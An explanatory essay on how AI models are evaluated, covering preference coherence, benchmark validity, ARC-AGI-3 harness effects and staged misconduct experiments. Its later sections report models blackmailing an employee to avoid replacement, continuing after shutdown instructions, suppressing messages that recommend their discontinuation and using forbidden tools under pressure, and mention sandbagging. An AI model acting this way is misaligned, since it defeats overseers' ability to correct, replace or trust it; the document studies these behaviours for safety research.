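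When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with an outside statement, the share of choices in favour of the outcome rose or stayed level across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. In the rest, at least one improvement made the model less likely to choose the outcome. The general direction was still predictable, since a predictive model fitted to 80% of the comparisons separated choices for and against the outcome in the other 20% far better than one fitted after shuffling the versions (0.92 against 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

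The 59.5% is hard to interpret because a single dip of one answer in 20 counts as a failure, while a completely flat line counts as a success. The imaginary model that always answers "A" would choose the outcome 50% of the time at every level and pass every test. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices least often showed a statistically detectable upward trend. A flat line can be legitimate, since a model may choose even the worst version of a very good outcome over the statement. The study is therefore good evidence of local contradictions but weaker evidence of how the models rank.

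It also found no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, the nano, mini and standard versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the mini version still scored highest, and reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5. Three models from one family aren't enough to show whether coherence grows with model size, especially since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. This result also doesn't contradict the trend in *Utility Engineering*, which concerns how well a single scale predicts A/B choices. Larger models could become more predictable overall and still reverse their choices when an outcome changes slightly.

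### Tests without a known right answer

Economists have long faced a similar problem in valuing things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They ask people in surveys whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost, but they have no market price to check the answers against. So they developed tests of whether the answers change when they should and stay the same when they should. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these tests to six AI models using a published survey on water quality.

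Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a water clean-up that would raise its taxes for five years. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000 a year, the household's income, the size of the improvement and the region it covered, and collected ten votes for each combination. They could then check several predictions without knowing what clean water is worth. Support should fall as the tax rises. A household should be willing to pay at least as much for a larger plan as for a smaller one it contains, and less for a distant watershed than for its own. Richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones.

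Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at the first step because it voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the cost was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Its answers were perfectly repeatable but gave no usable estimate of value. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded to price as expected and matched every prediction the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling note that a bias tied to order or wording could have produced the flat responses. They plan to swap the options, which would also expose a model that always picks the first one.

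Another group of tests compares different ways of asking. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, even though it had always voted yes at $3,000. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming a figure. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used a similar check on models that estimate what a person would pay. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would need $10 to swap the first for the second. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

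A model can pass such tests and still give wrong answers. At the $75,000 income, Sonnet 5's values were about four times those of the original survey respondents, and Terra's were about six times. Alexander and Kling also point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Such a rule would be enough to predict the model's advice on water taxes, but it would give no reason to expect sensible advice about anything else.

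Economists also compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Researchers can similarly test whether a model's stated preferences predict its actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences estimated from choices with uncertain outcomes described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to make models work harder by using the models' preferences as incentives, but this had no reliable effect. A utility function can therefore fit a model's A/B answers very well and still be a poor guide to what motivates its work, if anything does.

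### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Where a task does have a right answer, researchers can ask whether a model's errors are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

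Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 as the errors become inconsistent from run to run.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so they split the samples for each question at its median reasoning length. Errors were again less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

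*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can because of how the questions are built, not because of the models. In the Anthropic study, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This also suggests that length itself is not the cause. Long reasoning may instead be a sign that a run has gone badly or that the model is unsure.

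The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed flat or got worse, though these results were noisy. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's summary gave too much weight to the cases where larger models did worse. He also objected to the word "incoherence", because a model with tiny errors that are nearly all variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it could be very good at pursuing a goal. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also revised its blog post, but still argued that inconsistent errors are good news, because a model making them is less likely to keep pursuing the same wrong goal.

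The measure is far from the ordinary idea of coherence. Suppose the right answer is C, and a model answers C in 27 of 30 runs and B in three. With squared error, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues computed, the error is 0.20, with 0.02 from bias and 0.18 from variance, so error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that sabotaged a task in one run out of ten, always in the same way, would get the same score. In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve the outcome it wants, but this is true only if the model acts on its goal in most runs. Another critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the score mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

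The measure also depends on what changes between samples. In this study, that was mainly the random seed, plus the worked examples in the prompt for two benchmarks. Any effect of wording that stays fixed across samples therefore counts as bias, even if another wording would reverse it. For example, if a question has four options and the correct answer is listed third, the model that always picks the first option gives the same wrong answer 30 times. Its error-incoherence is 0, so it looks like a model with a settled wrong belief. If the tester shuffles the options evenly across samples, the model picks each answer a quarter of the time and its error-incoherence rises to 0.5, although the model hasn't changed. To distinguish a wrong belief from a preference for a position, the tester has to vary the option order and measure the variance this causes separately from the variance between runs.

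## What success or failure in one set-up shows about capability

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that test whether an AI system can learn something unfamiliar. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the test, lists this score in its *Results* table. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored only 70.3% in the foundation's standard set-up.

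### Two set-ups for the same games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups for the previous version of the model, which scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and discards its private reasoning after each move, so the model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. It keeps the private reasoning from move to move and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

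According to ARC Prize, the standard set-up shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The 100% is the better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar games, because the adapter preserves the model's earlier thoughts and adds no knowledge of the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thoughts. The 70.3% measures a narrower skill, playing well with only one's own notes as memory, and is the relevant figure for someone whose software will also discard the model's reasoning.

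A score of 70.3% does not mean that the model solved 70% of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, scores each completed level as

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed and a is the number the model needed, with a cap for models that beat the human figure. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%. So would a model that matched people's efficiency but left the later levels of many games unfinished.

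The choice of set-up also affects how models compare:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the set-up, but the table's entries for the other two models match their adapter scores. Fable and Argon have almost the same score with the adapter but are 31 points apart without it, while Astra is ahead of Fable with the adapter and behind it without. A two-point lead with the adapter means little, because all three scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models, and ARC Prize runs each test only once.

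Because the table gives one score per model, it also exaggerates how fast OpenAI's models improved. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. In the standard set-up, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.95% score.

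### Why one success can outweigh many failures

A model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in at least one suitable set-up. Finding one such set-up is therefore enough to establish the ability, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out all of them. With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapter. Someone who had seen only the first score might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn these games at that setting. The score with the adapter shows that it could, and the lower score is no reason to doubt this.

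Failures are weak evidence of inability even when the set-up stays the same. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. A model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100, which matters if the user is an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a success. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models were unlikely to produce, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail them.

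A success is evidence of an ability only if it comes from that ability, as the example of the model that answered 57 to every question shows. Testers therefore have to check a success by removing possible sources of help and seeing whether the score holds up. When a model fails, they have to remove obstacles to see whether its score rises.

### When the set-up causes the failure

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two models' logs and reasoning to find out why they did so badly. OpenAI later saw similar behaviour in its newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which thought for a long time about each move and made little progress. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to the software. The standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move. It also deleted the oldest messages once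 a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. You can see from logs that a model is confused without being able to tell whether the weights are the cause, and OpenAI had to change the settings to find out. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same two settings in its products, so they were not special aids for this test. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in official scores to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the 13.3% to compare models, but not to treat it as a measure of what Sol can do.

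A small token budget can have the same effect as poor memory, and in these games the two interact. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester who used only the standard set-up would have greatly overestimated how much reasoning the games require. Unexpectedly, the model did better in the standard set-up with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the software keeps. However, these are single runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

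Limits on the number of actions can also hide an ability. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the software stopped a model that had used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. The paper argues that this barely affects scores, since a model that finished a level right at the limit would earn only 4% for it. That holds for the level itself, but a model stopped on the first of five levels never reaches the other four, which carry 14/15 of the weight. ARC Prize later observed that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics, so a model stopped on a slow first level might have done well on the rest. Raising the limit for a sample of games would show how often this happens.

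Tools can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a scaffold they built called Schema. The model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3%, reached 95.35% on the public games with Schema and the same weights. The later paper *Schema* (2026) concludes that frontier models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use it.

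That conclusion goes a little beyond the result, because the scaffold does more than remove obstacles. It also made the model keep the rules it wrote consistent with the game's earlier history, which the model hadn't done unprompted. In one game, a revision to the rules improved predictions for the current level but cut agreement with that history from 97.7% to 65.2%. With Schema's certification step, the final rules reproduced 99.6% of the history.

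The 95.35% is also somewhat inflated. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Suppose a game scores 90 or 40 with equal probability. Its average is 65, but this rule would raise it to 77.5 even if the extra effort made no difference. The rule can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%, but it makes the exact figure a poor estimate of the score from an ordinary run.

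A model may also fail at a task it is capable of doing. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, it switched off the safeguards in its products so that a blocked request wouldn't count as a lack of skill. This doesn't help if the cause is in the model's weights, as with refusal training or deliberate underperformance. The usual control is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on examples of the task done well. Suppose a model gets 30% on a chemistry test, then 85% after training on 50 solved problems from other topics. Fifty problems are unlikely to have taught it that much chemistry, so it probably had the knowledge already. To check, the tester can give the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge. If that model also jumps to 85%, the training taught the skill rather than revealing it.

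A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tester's methods are better at finding abilities that exist. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If the tester's methods would reveal the ability in 60% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability that this model has it from 50% to about 29%. If they would reveal it in 95%, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. A report that a model "could not" do something is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes how hard the testers tried.

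### When success has another cause

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Nobody would credit a model with that score, but real scaffolds can contain human solutions in less obvious forms, such as strategy hints or tools chosen for particular games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that gains on games the designers had seen do not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game is among the three that the paper names as targets for the scaffolds, so the example mainly shows that the harness helped in one game and not in the other.

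One control is to test a scaffold on games its designers have never seen. Another is to replace the model with a much weaker one. If the score hardly falls, it must come mostly from the scaffold. Some systems combine so many parts that a single score can't be credited to any one of them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and one submission switches to differently trained weights after six hours. Frieder attributes the performance to many design and training choices together.

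A model can also succeed because its training data included the test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Keeping test items secret is the most direct protection, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it hasn't published. Under its policy, the foundation also compares scores on public and unpublished tasks to look for overfitting, but this works only if the tester knows which set is harder. The policy describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder than the semi-private ones used to test commercial models, while the paper describes them as easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a gap that is unsurprising if the public games are easier but a warning sign of overfitting if they are harder.

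When a test is already public, researchers can write altered copies, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They think contamination is the likely reason, though the new questions might also be harder. A model trained before the original test appeared can serve as a control. If a recent model drops from 92% to 80% on the altered copies and the older one drops from 70% to 66% (invented figures), then about 4 points of the recent model's drop could be due to difficulty and about 8 to memorised items. This is a rough estimate, because the same change in difficulty can affect weak and strong models differently.

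Another option is to test the model on material newer than its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the model might have read about the flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. New items rule out memorised answers, but not extensive practice on items of the same kind. A developer could train a model on thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3 without ever seeing a secret one. A high score would then show that the model can play such games, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar things in general. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles. Inkling, a general-purpose model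 from Thinking Machines, is listed at 36.5% in ARC Prize's table. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but even similar scores on identical tasks would not suggest that the models have similar abilities elsewhere.

Shortcuts are a problem even when every item is new. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to exclude games that a player could win by pressing buttons at random, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 attempts per level. By the paper's calculation, though, random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts. The scoring formula gives more protection against random play, since a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1% for the level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it can't have won mainly by trial and error.

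### A review of 445 benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 has much more detailed documentation than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers design benchmarks, starting with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it.

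| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | About 22% | Nobody can check whether the tasks fit the name |
| Items reused from other benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% | Models may have seen them in training |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% | Important kinds of task may be missing |
| A structured answer format such as JSON, at least in part | 21.1% | Formatting errors look like a lack of skill |
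| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% | The link from score to ability is an assumption |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84% | Chance differences look like real ones |

Even where a paper defined its subject, the definition was contested in nearly half of cases, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The choice of items can also matter in subtle ways. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on it wouldn't predict performance on problems with larger numbers. Freiesleben uses the psychologists' term "construct underrepresentation" for a test's failure to cover part of what it is supposed to measure.

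The review counts risky design choices, but it did not rerun the benchmarks to see how many conclusions were wrong. A benchmark without error bars may still rank models correctly if the gaps are large. The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent, with agreement averaging 0.52 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on 46 papers that two people reviewed. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, as well as everything since 2024.

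Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, despite likely contamination. But they question describing the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark doesn't separate the three skills.

### Ranking models without naming an ability

Many users arguably don't need a benchmark to measure reasoning or any other named ability. They want to know which model to choose, and a score can help with that as long as models that do better on the benchmark also tend to do better at the user's work. The rebuilt ImageNet gives this argument some support. The image classifiers kept their ranking on it even though their scores fell, so someone who had picked the best one by its original score would still have picked well.

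But the claim that a ranking carries over to other tasks also needs evidence. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra comes second to Claude Fable 5.2. Astra leads by 79 to 75 on a test of physical planning for robots, where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also scores 78. Fable leads on factual knowledge and a set of difficult physics problems. The overall order depends partly on how much weight each test gets, and a robotics company that relied on the index would pick a different model than the robotics test favours. In ARC-AGI-3, changing only the memory settings changed the order of the same two models. A company can deal with this by running the leading candidates on its own tasks, inside its own software, much as the law firm sampled its own requests.

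A ranking helps little when the decision depends on an absolute level. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help people break into computer systems needs to know whether the model can write working attacks. Ranking third at this task doesn't show that it can, because the top three models might all be able to write them, or none might.

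## Experiments on what drives misconduct in staged scenarios

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do and how it would use those abilities when nobody has asked for harm. Serious misconduct is rare in ordinary tests, so researchers write fictional situations where a model could lie, break a rule or commit sabotage, and record how it behaves.

### What a blackmail scenario can prove

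The best-known of these scenarios comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. A model works as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the messages that the company plans to replace it and that an employee who stands in the model's way is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair, though nobody had told them to do anything wrong. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the study, has said it was meant as an existence proof that there are situations in which models do something seriously wrong without instructions, despite extensive training against it.

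The blackmail shows that current safety training is not good enough to stop a careful developer's models from acting flagrantly against the developer's intentions. Some critics disagree because the scenario is so bizarre that they can't say what the right behaviour would be. But the conclusion is about developers' intentions, and Anthropic clearly did not intend its models to blackmail people.

One pessimistic view is only that the training sometimes fails, for whatever reason. A stronger version adds that it fails because of instrumental convergence. Theorists argue that an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down or changed, since it could then no longer pursue that goal. The blackmail is compatible with both views. The model may have been protecting its goal, or it may have been continuing a story in which an affair and a looming deadline make blackmail the obvious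 next event. A model that was continuing the story might behave well in an office with less drama, while one that was protecting its goal might misbehave wherever that would help and go unnoticed.

### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* argues that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, repeats mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

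The paper finds similar problems in reports about AI. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The blackmail study likewise acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario blocked other ways of achieving the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

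The most useful part of the critique concerns control conditions. In one experiment, models were solving mathematics problems when they received an instruction to shut down, and some carried on. The models had two conflicting instructions, so those that continued may not have been resisting shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* suggests that a model might waver in the same way if a prompt told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better. The paper doesn't run this comparison. If models ignored the shutdown instruction more often than an equally clear instruction about desserts, the subject of the instruction would matter, and the conflict alone would not explain the result.

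The critique is less convincing where it compares misconduct in a single scenario to a tennis player's one bad line call, which could be an honest mistake. If a model blackmails someone in many separate runs of the same scenario, the result is repeatable, though perhaps only in that scenario, as with the 50 cautious answers to a single prompt.

### Twelve changes in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve on the criticised experiments by measuring how much misconduct changes when one feature of a scenario changes. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also employs the critics. They built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same story. In one, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another,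 a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system.

They call the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because a model might do these things without having bad values. For example, some models recommended deploying a system despite evidence of cheating because they hadn't read all the files.

The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They classed six as strategic, meaning that these should matter to an agent weighing whether misconduct would serve its goals.

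| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims clash with the model's | Among the largest |
| Threat | Replacement, a milder threat or none | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether people will review its actions | Rarely large, and inconsistent |
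| Efficacy | Whether the misconduct would achieve anything | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people can read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction on misconduct | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | Among the largest |
| Instruction on independence | From acting alone to deferring to people | Among the largest |
| Instruction on reasoning | How to think about the task | Smaller |
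| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | Differs between developers |
| Date | When the story takes place | No clear pattern |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the written reasoning | Very small |

The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A table of raw misconduct rates would have been misleading. GPT-5 never misbehaved in 5,309 runs across ten of the environments, but in the eleventh it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of runs. Its average would therefore depend almost entirely on how often the researchers used that environment.

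### Working with odds

Järviniemi and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic model:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. The number b sets a separate starting level for each pairing of model and environment, so a model that often misbehaves doesn't automatically seem more sensitive to threats or goals.

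If a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 2, it doubles the odds of misconduct. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Doubling this gives about 0.105, which converts to a probability of 9.5% (0.105 / 1.105). The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 50% to 67%, and a rate of 90% to about 95%. Doubling the odds therefore nearly doubles the rate only when the behaviour is rare.

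Effects on the odds multiply. If an instruction to act independently triples the odds and a goal conflict doubles them, both together multiply them by six, which would raise a 5% rate of misconduct to 24%. This assumes that neither factor changes the effect of the other. The researchers checked a few interactions and found none that were significant, but they didn't study them in depth.

Using odds also avoids misleading comparisons between percentage-point changes. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2.

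### Whether strategic factors explain the behaviour

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the model with only the strategic factors, with only the non-strategic ones, with all 12 and with none. They measured how much each set improved the fit over having no factors, and calculated

strategic share = [gain(strategic) + gain(all) − gain(non-strategic)] / [2 × gain(all)]

If the strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50 and all 12 together by 100 (invented figures), the strategic factors would add 60 units when included first and 50 (100 − 50) when included after the others. The average is 55 units, so the strategic share would be 55% of the total improvement.

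For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend with capability. They conclude that strategic features are relevant to predicting misconduct, but they are unsure how to interpret the exact share.

The share covers only the variation that the 12 factors explain, so it doesn't mean that half of the misconduct was scheming. In several environments, the factors left much of the predictable variation unexplained. The share also depends on which factors the researchers chose and how forcefully they wrote them. A threat spread over several paragraphs may have a greater effect than one mentioned in passing, even if both matter equally to the model.

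The classification is also a problem because it counts giving a model a goal in its system prompt as strategic, though a model that simply follows instructions would respond to the goal too. One such prompt stated that practical outcomes take priority over abstract principles and that the model should support decisions that maximise business value. If the model then withholds an email that could cost the company money, it may be scheming or just following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their classification is a judgement call.

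The efficacy factor distinguishes these explanations better. An agent that misbehaves to achieve something should stop when the misconduct can't work, for instance because the person it wants to keep from learning some news will hear it at a meeting anyway. Making the misconduct futile had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take that as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But they had described efficacy more subtly than threats and conflicts, and they didn't know whether the models had understood that the action was pointless.

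Goal instructions and goal conflicts gave the most consistent results. When either had a statistically significant effect on a model in an environment, it increased misconduct, as expected, in 92% of cases. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one environment or one model. The figure excludes cases without a significant effect, so it doesn't measure how often goal instructions or goal conflicts increase misconduct overall.

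More capable models also seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that trend came from one environment. In it, a manager asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a company's choice of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misconduct. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the manager to confirm first when there was one. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the purchase was already approved, that reopening it could cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and that switching chips would mean the end of the company's AI assistant. Either a model protecting itself or a conscientious employee might stall in this way.

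When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The direction of the effects stayed about as consistent. The study therefore supports the claim that conflicting goals tend to increase unsanctioned behaviour, but offers much weaker support for the claim that this tendency grows with capability.

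### Scenarios tuned until they misfire

The first versions of the environments typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared. This is common in the field, and it can create evidence for a cause that doesn't exist. Järviniemi and colleagues call the mistake circular analysis.

Suppose that threats make no difference to a model on average, but small details of wording sometimes do. A tester writes 30 versions of a scenario, each with a threat to replace the model. The model behaves well in 29 of them and resorts to blackmail 40% of the time in the other. The tester keeps that version and deletes the threat as a control, and the rate falls to 15%. This drop doesn't show that the threat caused most of the blackmail, because the tester had selected an unusually effective text and almost any substantial edit would probably make it less effective, which statisticians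 call regression to the mean.

If the tester had written the 30 versions without a threat, kept the one with the highest blackmail rate and then added a threat to it, the rate would probably also have fallen. The tester would have concluded that threats prevent blackmail. Running each version thousands of times wouldn't help, because 40% and 15% could be the true rates for those two texts. The error comes from choosing a text for its high rate under one condition and then comparing that rate with its rate under another condition.

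Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of the 12 factors and looked for changes that raised misconduct on average. They also chose the models for these trials at random so they wouldn't tune the environments to one model's weaknesses. They had registered their research questions and main analysis in advance.

These precautions helped, but the random choices were not evenly weighted. To see more misconduct, the researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of samples and an explicit goal in 89%, while each of the three instructions against misconduct appeared in only 5%. Revisions were therefore more likely to survive if they worked when a conflict was present, which could exaggerate the effect of conflicts. The researchers mention this bias and think it is small. A stricter design would give every setting equal weight during rewriting, or measure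 the effects in new, untuned scenarios.

Fully solving the problem of circular analysis would still leave the scenarios unusual. The researchers had optimised them to produce misconduct, and some models wrote that they might be in a test. The estimated effects may not hold in an ordinary office, even if they are right for these scenarios.

### Misconduct under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) studied another possible cause, pressure to finish a task, in *PropensityBench*. They gave 12 models simulated work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources for itself). In each scenario, the model could use a safe tool or a forbidden one, and its instructions warned of the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error that was not the model's fault, so the model could finish the task only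 by using the forbidden tool.

After an opening stage with no added pressure, the model received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like a deadline, the company's finances or the model's own replacement. A scenario counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

| Model | Opening stage only | All stages | All stages, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
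| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
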